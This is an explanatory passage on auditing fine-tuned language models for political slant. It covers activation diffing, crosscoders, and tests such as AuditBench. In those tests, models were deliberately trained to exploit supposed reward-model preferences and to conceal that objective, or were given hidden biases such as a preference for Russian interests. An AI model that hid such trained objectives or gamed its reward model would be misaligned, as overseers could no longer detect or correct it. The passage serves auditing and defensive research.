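Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of the models they were fine-tuned from. They averaged the differences over the first few tokens of 10,000 random texts and converted the averages into related words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", although the texts had nothing to do with baking. An AI agent that could see these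 results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only question the models.

When the researchers mixed unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, most of the trace disappeared. A commercial developer's training data is usually a broad mixture, so a political dataset in it might leave no readable trace. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) had more success with mixed data by comparing the probabilities that the two versions assign to every possible next word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how to turn activation differences into sentences, using only prompts that give no hint of the trained behaviour.

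Researchers can also compare models from different companies. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a tool to separate activation patterns that two models share from those found in only one. In Qwen, but not in Llama, it found a pattern associated with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Suppressing this pattern led Qwen to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. In Llama, the tool found a pattern for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

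The Qwen experiment is good evidence that the pattern helps control the model's answers, but it doesn't show how the pattern got there. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), which describes the same research, says the behaviours could come from deliberate training or emerge unintentionally from the data, and that the method "does not determine their origin". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that some patterns that seem to belong to one model may partly result from how the researchers trained the comparison tool.

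Internal measurements can also disagree with a model's answers. Tam found that a post-trained Llama model's average activation was on the Republican side of the dividing line, even though its answers to the same prompts were balanced. In Kaplan's experiment, fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice moved an internal measure of power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful advice then moved it, but the correct advice didn't make the model behave worse. On some internal measures, two seeds could differ by about 20% of the full shift. Activation comparisons therefore need neutral copies and several seeds, just as tests of answers do.

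### Searching for planted objectives

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether auditors could find an objective deliberately trained into a model. Kocher and colleagues write that the model learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they score recipes higher for including chocolate. Further training taught it to hide these beliefs. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective, which was to exploit those supposed preferences.

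Kocher and colleagues later tried their method on an open replication of that model. The words whose probability had risen most, such as "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. But the researchers already had the list of beliefs. An auditor without it would see "chocolate" and still have to work out what the model had learned about it.

*AuditBench* extends the exercise to 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigated each model, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many openings for the tested model to continue as plain text. Tools that read activations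 generally helped less.

The results for AI regulation are the most relevant to political slant. In one of the models, ordinary chat revealed the planted scepticism in only 1 of 16 runs. The number rose to 8 with a tool that broke the model's activations into interpretable parts, and to 14 with a tool that described the activations in words. Forcing the model to begin its replies with chosen phrases, again with help from a second model, revealed the scepticism in 15 runs. General questioning can therefore easily miss a slant on one narrow subject.

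Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. Across the tools, the agent's average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest kind of training and 22.2% for the hardest. Failing to find a political objective in a commercial model is therefore weak evidence that it has none. Finding one would not identify its source, which the organisers of these exercises knew only because they had planted the behaviour themselves. For an attribution claim, such searches are most useful for suggesting which dataset to test as D.

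### Results that would count against the claim

Before running the experiment, the critics and the developer should agree on which results would weaken the claim:

- The no-D copies have the same slant as the D copies, which would point to the checkpoint or to other data.
- The neutral copies move as far as the D copies, which would point to fine-tuning in general.
- The difference disappears when the score uses mirrored questions, which would point to a habit of agreeing.
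- Answers to non-political questions change just as much, which would point to a general change in how the model answers.
- Copies trained on D differ from one another as much as they differ from the neutral copies.

An effect limited to one wording, issue or kind of asker would narrow the claim without refuting it.

A test that finds no effect doesn't prove that there is none. Suppose the D copies score 0.01 further left than the neutral copies, with a standard error of 0.038. The 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to the right to 0.07 to the left. That counts against a claimed effect of 0.10 but is consistent with one of 0.05. Kaplan reports the largest change that each null result doesn't rule out, and researchers running a political test should do the same.

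Dataset D could also matter even if removing it changes nothing. If the developer trained on another dataset with the same lean, either one might be enough to produce the slant, so it would remain without D. The tester can check this by training copies of the model without the other dataset, and copies without both. If the slant disappears only when both are missing, either dataset is enough to produce it, and it would be misleading to conclude that either one played no part.

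### Adding evidence of intent

Even a clear positive result would show only that D shifted the model's political slant. To show that anyone chose D for that purpose, the critics would need records from before the training, such as a message proposing D because of its politics.

The most useful record would be an internal company report on an earlier version of this experiment. If staff had compared models with and without D, seen the political shift and kept D because of it, their report would establish that D caused the shift and that they intended it.
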